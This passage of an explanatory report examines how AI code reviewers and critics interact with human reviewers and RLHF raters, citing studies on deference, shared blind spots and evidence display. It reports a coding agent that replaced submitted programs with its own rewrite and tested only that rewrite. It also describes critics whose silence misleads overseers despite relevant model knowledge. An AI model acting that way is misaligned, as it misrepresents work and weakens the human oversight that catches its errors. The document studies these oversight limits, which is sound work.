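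After removing the programs that turned out to be defective, Farrag found that when a model rejected a correct program, its proposed edit failed the tests or did not run in 35 of 121 cases (28.9%). On the audited labels, the figure was 17.5%. When a model rejected a defective program, its edit passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

The table estimates what would happen if authors applied every proposed edit without checking it, using the 5.9% rate of false rejections and the 28.9% rate of harmful edits.

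| Per 100 submissions | 1 has a defect | 10 have a defect | 30 have a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Defective programs rejected | 1.0 | 9.9 | 29.8 |
| Defective programs repaired | 0.9 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Correct programs broken | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Faulty programs at the end | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

If ten programs in 100 are defective, obeying every comment cuts that number to about two, even though a third of the comments are false alarms. But if only one in 100 is defective, obeying every comment leaves more faulty programs than there were at the start. The break-even point is about two in 100, or anywhere from one to three given the uncertainty about harmful edits. An AI reviewer that helps with rough first drafts could therefore do harm on code that a careful author has already tested, if the author applies its edits without checking them.

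These figures probably make following an AI reviewer's comments look more beneficial than it is on real projects. The programs were short and self-contained, most of their defects had been planted, and none could contain a defect like the one in the invoice page, which depends on the company's plans for its databases. Comments on real projects also include requests for changes in style and structure, which take time even when they break nothing.

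Running the tests after each edit would catch the failures counted here. But to find out whether a complaint is true, an author has to run the original program on the input that supposedly breaks it, because a rewrite that passes its tests doesn't show that the original was faulty. Farrag also tried a coding agent that could run programs while reviewing them. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran any commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite.

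### What practitioners say

The blog posts and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed contain opinion, not measured behaviour. The researchers warn that such writing overrepresents enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and that AI may have written some of it.

Some developers say an AI reviewer handles routine problems and lets them concentrate on design. Others say it catches style problems but misses more serious ones, such as failures that occur only when many people use a program at once, and its approval creates false confidence. Several describe colleagues approving code because it looks polished. One complains that people now judge what a program produces without understanding how it works.

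Most of these accounts concern reviewers, and many concern AI-written code, whether a person or an AI reviews it. They offer little evidence about developers who edit their work to please an AI reviewer. The researchers' own GitHub data also give some reason to doubt the common prediction that human review will gradually disappear. The share of merged pull requests by AI agents that no human had reviewed was over 50% in mid-2025, but by early 2026 it had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests. Some of the recorded reviews may still have been quick skims.

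Surveys reach people who don't write blog posts, but they also rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 12% said they relied on another AI tool when reviewing the agents' code.

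Developers who are free to ignore an AI reviewer may stop using it. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which nine experienced developers were asked to use one for fifteen days. Two used it regularly, five used it sometimes and two used it once. Four complained that it sometimes just explained their code back to them. The tool ran on models that are now very old, so the trial is weak evidence of how developers would treat a current tool.

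### What changes after a team adopts AI review

Xu and colleagues studied 689 maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, before and after Copilot began reviewing pull requests they handled. The comparison group was 1,902 maintainers who did not use it. After adoption, the average pull request from a human account added 14% fewer lines and changed 34% fewer files. Human-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed also merged slightly faster than those it didn't review.

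The researchers suggest that contributors may be tailoring their work to the AI reviewer. Smaller changes are also easier for people to review, so this could be an improvement, and the data don't show why contributors made them. Maintainers chose whether to adopt Copilot, and may have changed other habits at the same time. Part of the drop in size could also be an artefact. The number of human pull requests rose at first and later fell below the comparison group's. If the researchers recorded months without any as having a size of zero, a fall in the number of pull requests would show up as a drop in their size.

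In one case, a contributor and an AI reviewer, Copilot, went back and forth for so long that the pull request grew well beyond its original purpose. The maintainer asked the contributor to split it up, writing, "It seems to attempt to do everything at once."

No published study appears to have compared how many defects surface in merged code before and after a team adopts AI review, so it is unclear whether the software gets better. The closest studies are of AI that writes code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its engineers to double their output. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026)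 found no reliable change in bug reports or failed automated checks after open-source projects adopted coding agents.

A company could test whether developers shift effort toward what an AI reviewer checks by introducing the reviewer in randomly chosen teams and tracing later defects back to the changes that caused them. It would have to count the kinds of defects the reviewer checks for separately from the kinds it doesn't, because the total could fall even if unchecked defects increased.

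## Whether human reviewers catch what the critic misses

When an AI reviewer misses a defect, the human reviewer may still find it. If each misses half of all defects, a quarter will get past both if the defects the AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the rest, and if the person reviews just as well with the AI's comments as without them. There is reason to doubt both assumptions.

### The arithmetic of two checks

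Let *c*(*x*) be the chance that the critic misses a particular defect *x*, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the human reviewer misses it. If the reviewer has not seen the critic's comments, the average chance that both miss a defect is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{c}\,\bar{h} + \operatorname{cov}(c, h)$$

The first term is the product of the two average miss rates. The second is the covariance of *c* and *h*. It is positive if defects hard for the critic tend to be hard for the person too, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses.

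In an invented example, a program has equal numbers of coding slips and design faults. The critic misses 20% of the slips and 80% of the design faults, so it misses half of all defects. The table shows three human reviewers who also miss half of all defects.

| What the human reviewer misses | Slips that both miss | Design faults that both miss | All defects that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of slips, 80% of design faults | 4% | 64% | 34% |
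| 50% of each | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 80% of slips, 20% of design faults | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The three reviewers look equally good when judged alone, but when they work after this critic, the first lets through more than twice as many defects as the third.

In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) derived this result for any two ways of finding faults in a program. They illustrated it with an experiment on railway-signalling software, in which 27 students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 others by testing it. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate what a pair of people would miss.

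| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| A reader and a tester, by multiplying their rates | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| A reader and a tester, fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two code readers, fault by fault | 23.5% | 25.3% |

In the second program the covariance was negative, so a reader and a tester did better together than they would have if their misses were independent. The two methods tended to miss different kinds of faults. Across both programs, code readers missed 70% of the faults that involved labels for a train's route, while testers missed 29%. For the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

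In this model, the chance that two people using the same method both miss a fault is never lower than the product of their individual miss rates, because faults that are hard for one are hard for the other. The same is true of running an AI reviewer twice, since the second run will probably miss most of the faults that the AI is bad at finding.

### How a critic changes what the human reviewer misses

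Human reviewers and AI critics often struggle to catch the same defects because they lack the same information. In the invoice case, a colleague from another team might have known as little as the AI reviewer about the plan to abandon the old database. Someone working on the move to the new database would have been a much better second reviewer, even if they were worse at spotting ordinary bugs.

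Authors also affect the result by fixing what the critic reports before a colleague sees the work. Suppose the program in the first table starts with 100 slips and 100 design faults. After the author fixes everything the critic found, 20 slips and 80 design faults remain. The first reviewer would have caught half of the original defects but catches only 32% of the remaining ones. A manager who saw the catch rate fall from 50% to 32% might suspect that the reviewer relies too much on the critic, although the reviewer is working exactly as before. If authors also neglected design faults because the critic seldom reports them, the program would start with more of them, and about 19 of every 30 extra design faults would get past both the critic and this reviewer.

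Finally, the human reviewer may defer to the critic, which would raise *h* when the critic reports nothing. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) considers this problem for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The paper points out that the formula for two separate checks no longer applies if the software's marks change how the person reads the image. Researchers then have to measure the person's miss rate separately for cancers that the software marks and those it doesn't.

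Their example uses invented figures of a realistic size:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Person misses, when the software has marked the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Person misses, when the software has not | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the person misses 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, the person's miss rate falls only to 18.7%, because people find most easy cancers with or without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are far rarer. The person would still miss 16.6% with perfect software, since people sometimes dismiss correct marks. All this assumes that people react to the improved software as they did before. Strigini and colleagues warn that people might pay less attention if they noticed the software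 had become more reliable.

### Developers who start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on code, which analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. All but one were working professionals, and they had 11 years of programming experience on average. They reviewed six small programs, such as a to-do list and a number converter, each written in both Java and Python. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Some were logic bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16, but most were problems such as duplicated code and misleading documentation.

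Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed all the planted issues. The researchers had written this review but told the developers it was automatic. There were 24 reviews in each condition, covering the same mix of programs.

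| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of all kinds per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review | None supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |

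GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who received them ended up with the same median share of those issues as developers who started without a review.

The AI alone found 42% of the planted issues, and developers alone found 50%. If the AI and the developer had worked separately and their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed 58% × 50% = 29% of the issues, so together they would have found about 71%. They actually found 50%, only 8 points more than the AI alone. This implies that developers caught about 14% (8/58) of the issues the AI had missed, compared with 50% of all issues when working alone.

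The 14% is a rough estimate. It treats the 50%, which is a median, as if it were a mean like the 42%. It also assumes that developers kept every planted issue the AI reported. They kept 89% of its comments overall, and if they kept planted issues at the same rate, they would have caught about 22% of the issues the AI missed.

The issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people. Tufano and colleagues do not report how many of those issues the unaided developers found, which would be the fairest comparison. But their overall rate of 50% limits the possibilities:

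| If unaided developers found this share of what the AI found | They found this share of what it missed | Two separate checks would find |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 36% | 63% |
| 90% | 21% | 54% |
| 100% | 14% | 50% |

Shared difficulty could explain the whole result only if developers working alone had found every planted issue that GPT-4 found. That is unlikely, so the AI review probably made developers worse at finding the issues GPT-4 missed, though we can't tell from these figures by how much.

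Tufano and colleagues also found almost no difference between working alone and starting from GPT-4's review when they used a statistical model that allows for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience. But the margin of error is wide. If the rate is 50% for developers working alone, the true rate with GPT-4's help could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 66%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the model treats issues in the same review as independent. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the AI review, though the full gain to 71% looks unlikely.

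### Where the developers looked

Developers who started from an AI review tended to comment on the lines it had already mentioned, while those working alone chose different parts of the code from one another. So the number of different lines covered fell from 484 to 371, even though individual reviews covered about as many lines in all three conditions. A team that asks two people to review a change loses some of the benefit if both start from the same AI review.

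Developers who started from GPT-4's review also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 per review compared with 7.7 for those working alone. Part of this drop was inevitable, because GPT-4 had already reported some problems they would have found themselves. Two outside developers rated the additional issues from GPT-4 as less serious, on average, than the planted ones. So the developers who started from GPT-4's review submitted more comments but did not find more of the serious problems.

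The developers seem to have shifted their attention to the AI's comments rather than relaxed and relied on the AI to do the work. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments took 14 minutes longer on average, although the difference could be due to chance and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Even developers given a complete and correct list of the planted issues took no less time than those working alone. They had to read each comment, find the code it referred to and decide whether it was right. Developers' confidence in their reviews was about the same in all three conditions.

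GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one should find more than 42% of such issues. A better critic would leave fewer defects for the human reviewer to miss, but deference could still increase the number missed by the same proportion. Suppose a critic finds 80% of defects. A reviewer who catches half of the rest leaves 10 defects in every 100, while one who catches 14% leaves 17. With GPT-4's 42%, they leave 29 and 50. In both cases, the second reviewer leaves about 70% more defects than the first.

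The programs were also small and needed no special knowledge. People who know a project well might add more to an AI review of it than these developers could. Some participants may never have used an AI reviewer, and with practice they might have learned what it tends to miss or come to trust it more.

Comments from an earlier review sometimes help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one type of mistake may remind people to look for it elsewhere, although a long list of specific lines may keep them busy with those lines. The order of files can also affect attention. In another experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, with 106 people, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in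 the files they saw first.

### Code with an AI label

People may also review code differently when they think an AI wrote it, whether or not an AI has reviewed it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. The participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

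The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. But participants spent longer looking at the labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on one 25-line passage, though it made little difference for very short passages.

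This is evidence against the idea that reviewers automatically skim code they believe an AI wrote. It doesn't contradict Tufano and colleagues, because the study had no AI reviewer whose comments or silence could influence participants. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The session was also short and covered four files, so it did not reproduce the volume of AI-written code that practitioners blame for skimming.

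The interviews also suggest that expectations affect which defects people look for. Twenty participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same standards, and twelve said they did not. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors from it, so they focused on readability and consistency with the rest of the code. Those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer who believes that an AI critic is good at logic might similarly focus on style and miss the logical errors that the critic missed.

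### Proofreading with a spelling checker

Evidence that skilled people find fewer errors with a critic's help is older than AI code review. In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 65 university students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on a university admissions test.

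The checker helped with the errors it flagged, especially for the weaker writers. But both groups also spoiled correct passages because the checker had flagged them. When the checker was off, the stronger writers did much better than the weaker ones on the errors it misses. When it was on, the stronger writers left nearly twice as many of those errors in the letter as when it was off, and did no better than the weaker writers.

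An early newspaper report gives a sense of the overall effect. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, which described results for 33 undergraduates, the average number of errors was:

| | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Students with higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 |
| Students with lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 |

These totals combine errors that students overlooked with correct text that they made wrong. In the full experiment, the result for unflagged errors comes from only five errors in one letter. The researchers also designed the letter so that half of the checker's flags would be wrong. In ordinary writing, the checker might be right much more often, and the same students could have produced a better letter with it than without it.

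This experiment has an advantage over the code study because the researchers knew which errors the checker missed and counted how many of those errors people found with and without it. The unflagged errors were the same for everyone, so shared difficulty can't explain the stronger writers' result.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Mammography offers similar comparisons, with trained professionals and much higher stakes. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked a group of 20 British radiologists and other breast-screening staff to read 60 sets of images, half of which showed cancer, and decide whether each woman should return for more tests. The readers could see marks from detection software, which the researchers knew had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. They did surprisingly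 badly, so the researchers gave the same images to 19 other readers without the software.

| Share of readers' decisions that correctly recalled the woman | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers where it marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers where it marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Of the other cancers that the software left completely unmarked, readers recalled 33% with the software and 54% without it.

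The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and fewer healthy women. Its readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, though either difference could be chance. The groups differed by 21 points on visible cancers that the software had not marked. If reluctance explains the whole 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, and had the same effect on unmarked ones, it would account for 9 of those 21 points and leave 12.

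The readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the same software, which usually put about two marks on each set of images. In that trial, only about 8% to 25% of the sets without marks showed cancer. In the new study the share was 33%, and nobody had warned the readers. Many did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. A programmer could be misled in the same way if an AI reviewer that had been reliable on routine changes started reviewing a part of the system that it handled badly.

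A larger or more natural collection of images would be a better guide to ordinary practice. Patient Care, a medical magazine, reports a study in which the effect was smaller. Among cancers that became apparent within a year, doctors found 82.7% of those the software marked without its help and 83.1% with it. Of those the software didn't mark, they found 37.4% without its help but only 30.1% with it. If those differences held generally, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for doctors to find more cancers overall with it.

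Current AI systems are much better than the software in these studies, but their mistakes can still mislead people. In an experiment reported by Inside Precision Medicine, researchers in Germany and the Netherlands had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers concluded that incorrect suggestions could make radiologists less accurate, however experienced they were.

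### Why skilled people may lose more

Galletta and his colleagues suspected that the stronger writers became lazy when the checker was on. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) offers another explanation. A weaker writer would overlook a difficult error anyway, so the lack of a warning makes no difference. A stronger writer searches as carefully as they would without the checker and notices that something may be wrong, but hesitates and takes the lack of a warning as a reason to leave the text alone.

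*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. It reanalysed the earlier mammography trial, in which 50 readers had examined 180 cases with and without the software. On average, the software had made no clear difference. But according to Gadala and colleagues' summary of the reanalysis, it helped weaker readers more than stronger ones, mostly with easier cancers, and made only the stronger readers worse on difficult cancers.

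A reviewer who has stopped searching out of laziness may never look at the faulty line, while one who defers to the AI critic will look at it, perhaps for some time, and move on. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving some reviewers an AI critic and using eye tracking to record whether they looked at the defects it had missed. The review times in Tufano and colleagues' experiment are a little more consistent with deference than with laziness, but developers may have spent the extra minutes checking the AI's comments instead of searching for other problems.

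Skill may not be the only thing that matters. *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword* (Wei and Nishimoto, 2026) reports a spelling test of 88 people, some of whom used spelling checkers in daily life. Among people who were good at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, users and non-users spelled about equally well. Among the rest, regular users did much worse than non-users. The researchers did not assign people to use a checker, so poor spellers may just rely on one more. If regular use does weaken people's spelling, a critic could raise *h* over the years even for work that people check without it.

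False alarms can also make people miss real problems. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers missed more possible cancers in unmarked areas when the software put more false marks elsewhere. If code reviewers respond the same way, OpenAI's formula for posting comments should include the defects they overlook while dealing with a false alarm as part of the damage it does.

But a company can't avoid this just by making its critic less sensitive. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct texts using a simulated spelling checker set to flag either more or fewer words. Which setting led to fewer mistakes depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier texts, the more sensitive setting reduced stronger writers' mistakes by 30%. Participants were not clearly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so asking reviewers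 which version of a critic they like is a poor way to learn which one helps them catch more defects.

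## Human-AI teams in scalable oversight

A rater who overlooks a defect in an AI system's work may help train a model that repeats it, whereas a defect missed in code review enters only one program. An AI critic can help raters find defects, but raters, like code reviewers, can defer to the critic or share its blind spots.

### From a model's answer to a rater's label

Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. The model writes an invoice page, and an AI critic comments that the page doesn't handle a database failure. A rater reads the code and the comment and gives the page 5 out of 7. The company uses thousands of such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the rating a person would give. The company then adjusts the coding model so that its output gets higher predicted ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

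If the critic and the rater both miss that the page checks logins against the old database, the rating will be too high, and training on it will make the model slightly more likely to produce similar pages. A company can also use ratings to evaluate a model, for example when deciding whether to release it. Errors in those ratings could lead the company to release a faulty model.

In this example, the rater is a person who reviews the model's code. If the company also has an AI critic check the ratings, the rater becomes an author, because the critic judges the rater's work. A rater who accepts the critic's mistaken view of the code is over-relying on it, but one who chooses a rating because the critic will agree with it is shaping their work to pass the critic, and may believe the rating is wrong.

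### Where people could aim at the critic

A company that scores raters by their agreement with an AI gives them a strong reason to copy it. Suppose an expert checks a share *g* of a rater's yes-or-no labels, and the company scores the rest by whether they match the AI's. The rater can see the AI's label, thinks it is wrong with probability *r*, and doesn't know which labels the expert will check. If the expert is always right, disagreeing with the AI earns credit with probability *gr*, and agreeing earns it with probability 1 − *gr*. Disagreeing therefore pays only when

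$$gr > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A rater who is 80% sure that the AI is wrong does better by agreeing with it unless the expert checks more than 62.5% of the labels.

The evidence that raters would respond this way is indirect. Job applicants and caption writers changed their behavior when they expected an AI to judge them, but they had to guess its criteria. The rater experiments described below compared people's answers with reference answers and did not reward agreement with an AI, so they measure over-reliance.

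In one documented case, experts fitted their submissions to an AI's verdict because they were instructed to. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that comments on errors in code. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written programs and asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder for both critics and the research team to find.

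A bug can pass a rule like this by luck. If a critic catches a bug 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing the bug at least once in three attempts. A contractor who only wanted to get bugs accepted could also favor oddities that confuse the critic over mistakes a model would really make. McAleese and colleagues don't report that anyone did this, but they warn that the planted bugs differed a good deal from natural ones.

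Engineers who need an automated approval leave the fullest record, for example in the logs of Cloudflare's AI reviewer. Those logs are direct evidence that people work under such requirements but, like resolved threads on GitHub, weak evidence that they shape their work to pass the critic.

### What the first AI critics added

OpenAI tested AI critics as an aid to human raters on summaries before it tried them on code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. Their measurements also suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. A critique that mentions no flaw can therefore mislead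 a rater even when the model has the information needed to spot one.

CriticGPT extended this approach to code from OpenAI's own training data. The contractors reviewing it had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs planted in the code than they did. Contractors wrote fewer comments when they worked alone, and they sometimes didn't know the programming libraries involved.

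Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with this help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. The aided contractors' reviews covered more of the serious problems than unaided contractors' reviews did, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own.

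However, the teams' reviews did not cover measurably more of the serious problems than CriticGPT's alone. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, and they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment likewise reported few of the planted issues that an AI's review had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they judged that 6% had such a problem.

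The 24% is a share of the answers CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% is a share of all the answers that second raters checked. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers rated flawless, it would have exposed serious problems in 6% of all such answers, the same share as a second rater. The comparison is good evidence that a critic can direct people to answers worth checking, but it doesn't show that the critic finds more problems in total.

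### Opportunity and risk

A person adds most to an AI system's judgement by being right in cases the system gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, drawn from eight datasets in six domains. The raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was safe, whether a model was lying, or whether a statement about a culture was true. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for AI, requiring a screening model to score below 70%.

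Three people normally answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer became the human verdict. Let *H* be 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *A* be the same for the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues define

$$\text{opportunity} = P(H=1, A=0)$$

$$\text{risk} = P(H=0, A=1)$$

Opportunity is the share of questions where using the human verdict would correct an AI mistake, and risk is the share where it would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one.

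Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%, which is Sonnet's accuracy plus the opportunity.

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent. The difference is the covariance in the formula for two separate checks. But pairing Sonnet with a second AI system would have been less useful than pairing it with people. On the questions held back for testing, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have given 74.9% accuracy, while choosing perfectly between people and either model would have given at least 78.1%.

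### What happened when raters saw the AI's answers

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could also change Gemini's answers.

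Overall accuracy barely moved. It went from 62.5% to 61.7% with the list of answers and to 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people became much worse on the questions that the model got wrong:

| Human accuracy | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers, compared with no help | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions, compared with no help | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

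Multiplying these rates by each model's accuracy gives the share of all questions in each category:

| Share of all questions | No help, against Sonnet | List of answers, against Sonnet | No help, against Gemini | Smaller questions, against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Only the model right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
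| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% |

With the list of answers, the risk fell, which is useful, but a perfect choice between the human verdict and Sonnet's would reach only 72.4%, down from 78.0%.

When a company trains a model on these verdicts, the kind of mistake raters make matters as well as the number. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but mistakes that raters share with the model consistently reward it for errors it already makes.

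The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. The list of answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions and by 6.2 points on a test of detecting lies. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions. They became more accurate on safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more inclined to approve plans.

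Raters often failed to use a correct answer they had been shown. On the lie-detection test, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on the list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the raters who picked an answer from the list picked the right one, fewer than if they had picked from three answers at random. Nobody had told them which answer Sonnet preferred, but they may have found the wrong answer or its rationale more convincing.

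The smaller questions were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. On the cultural questions, though, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so most raters were checking its answers instead of supplying information it lacked.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

These differences do not establish that the assistance caused the change. The researchers ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help, so the figures for unsafe plans could depend heavily on who those people were.

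Accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, as expected if people were adopting its answers. A simple difference in ability is unlikely to explain the main result, because a less able group should have done worse on both kinds of question. Adoption of the model's answers is an incomplete explanation, however, because the analysis used answers that the model had given separately, which were not always the advice that raters saw. The model could search the web when it answered the factual and cultural questions alone but not when it helped raters with them, so some raters may have received worse advice than the comparison implies.

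Shi and colleagues found and corrected two errors that had distorted the apparent effect of assistance. On one set of questions, each unaided verdict had combined about seven people's answers, and each aided verdict about three. A larger group's vote is usually more accurate, so unaided people looked better than they were. On another set, the software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of their formatting but kept nearly all the answers aided by the smaller questions, which made the assistance look better than it was. Either mistake could easily occur in other studies of human-AI teams.

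The researchers also looked for a rule for deciding when to trust people over the model. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. The opportunity of 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on what human judgement could add, and the methods they tested captured little of it on average.

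### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several raters.

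The researchers divided raters into ten groups and gave nine of them different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters scored as follows:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

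Showing raters the AI's full output helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. Showing them only the search results and quotations gave about half that benefit and did no detectable harm. A rater who reads a quotation still has to judge independently whether it supports the sentence. The quotations can also be sound when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and the raters' majority vote on the rest. This gave 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, both better than the AI alone. Some of the extra two points may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part in the evidence-aided one. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate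 the result.

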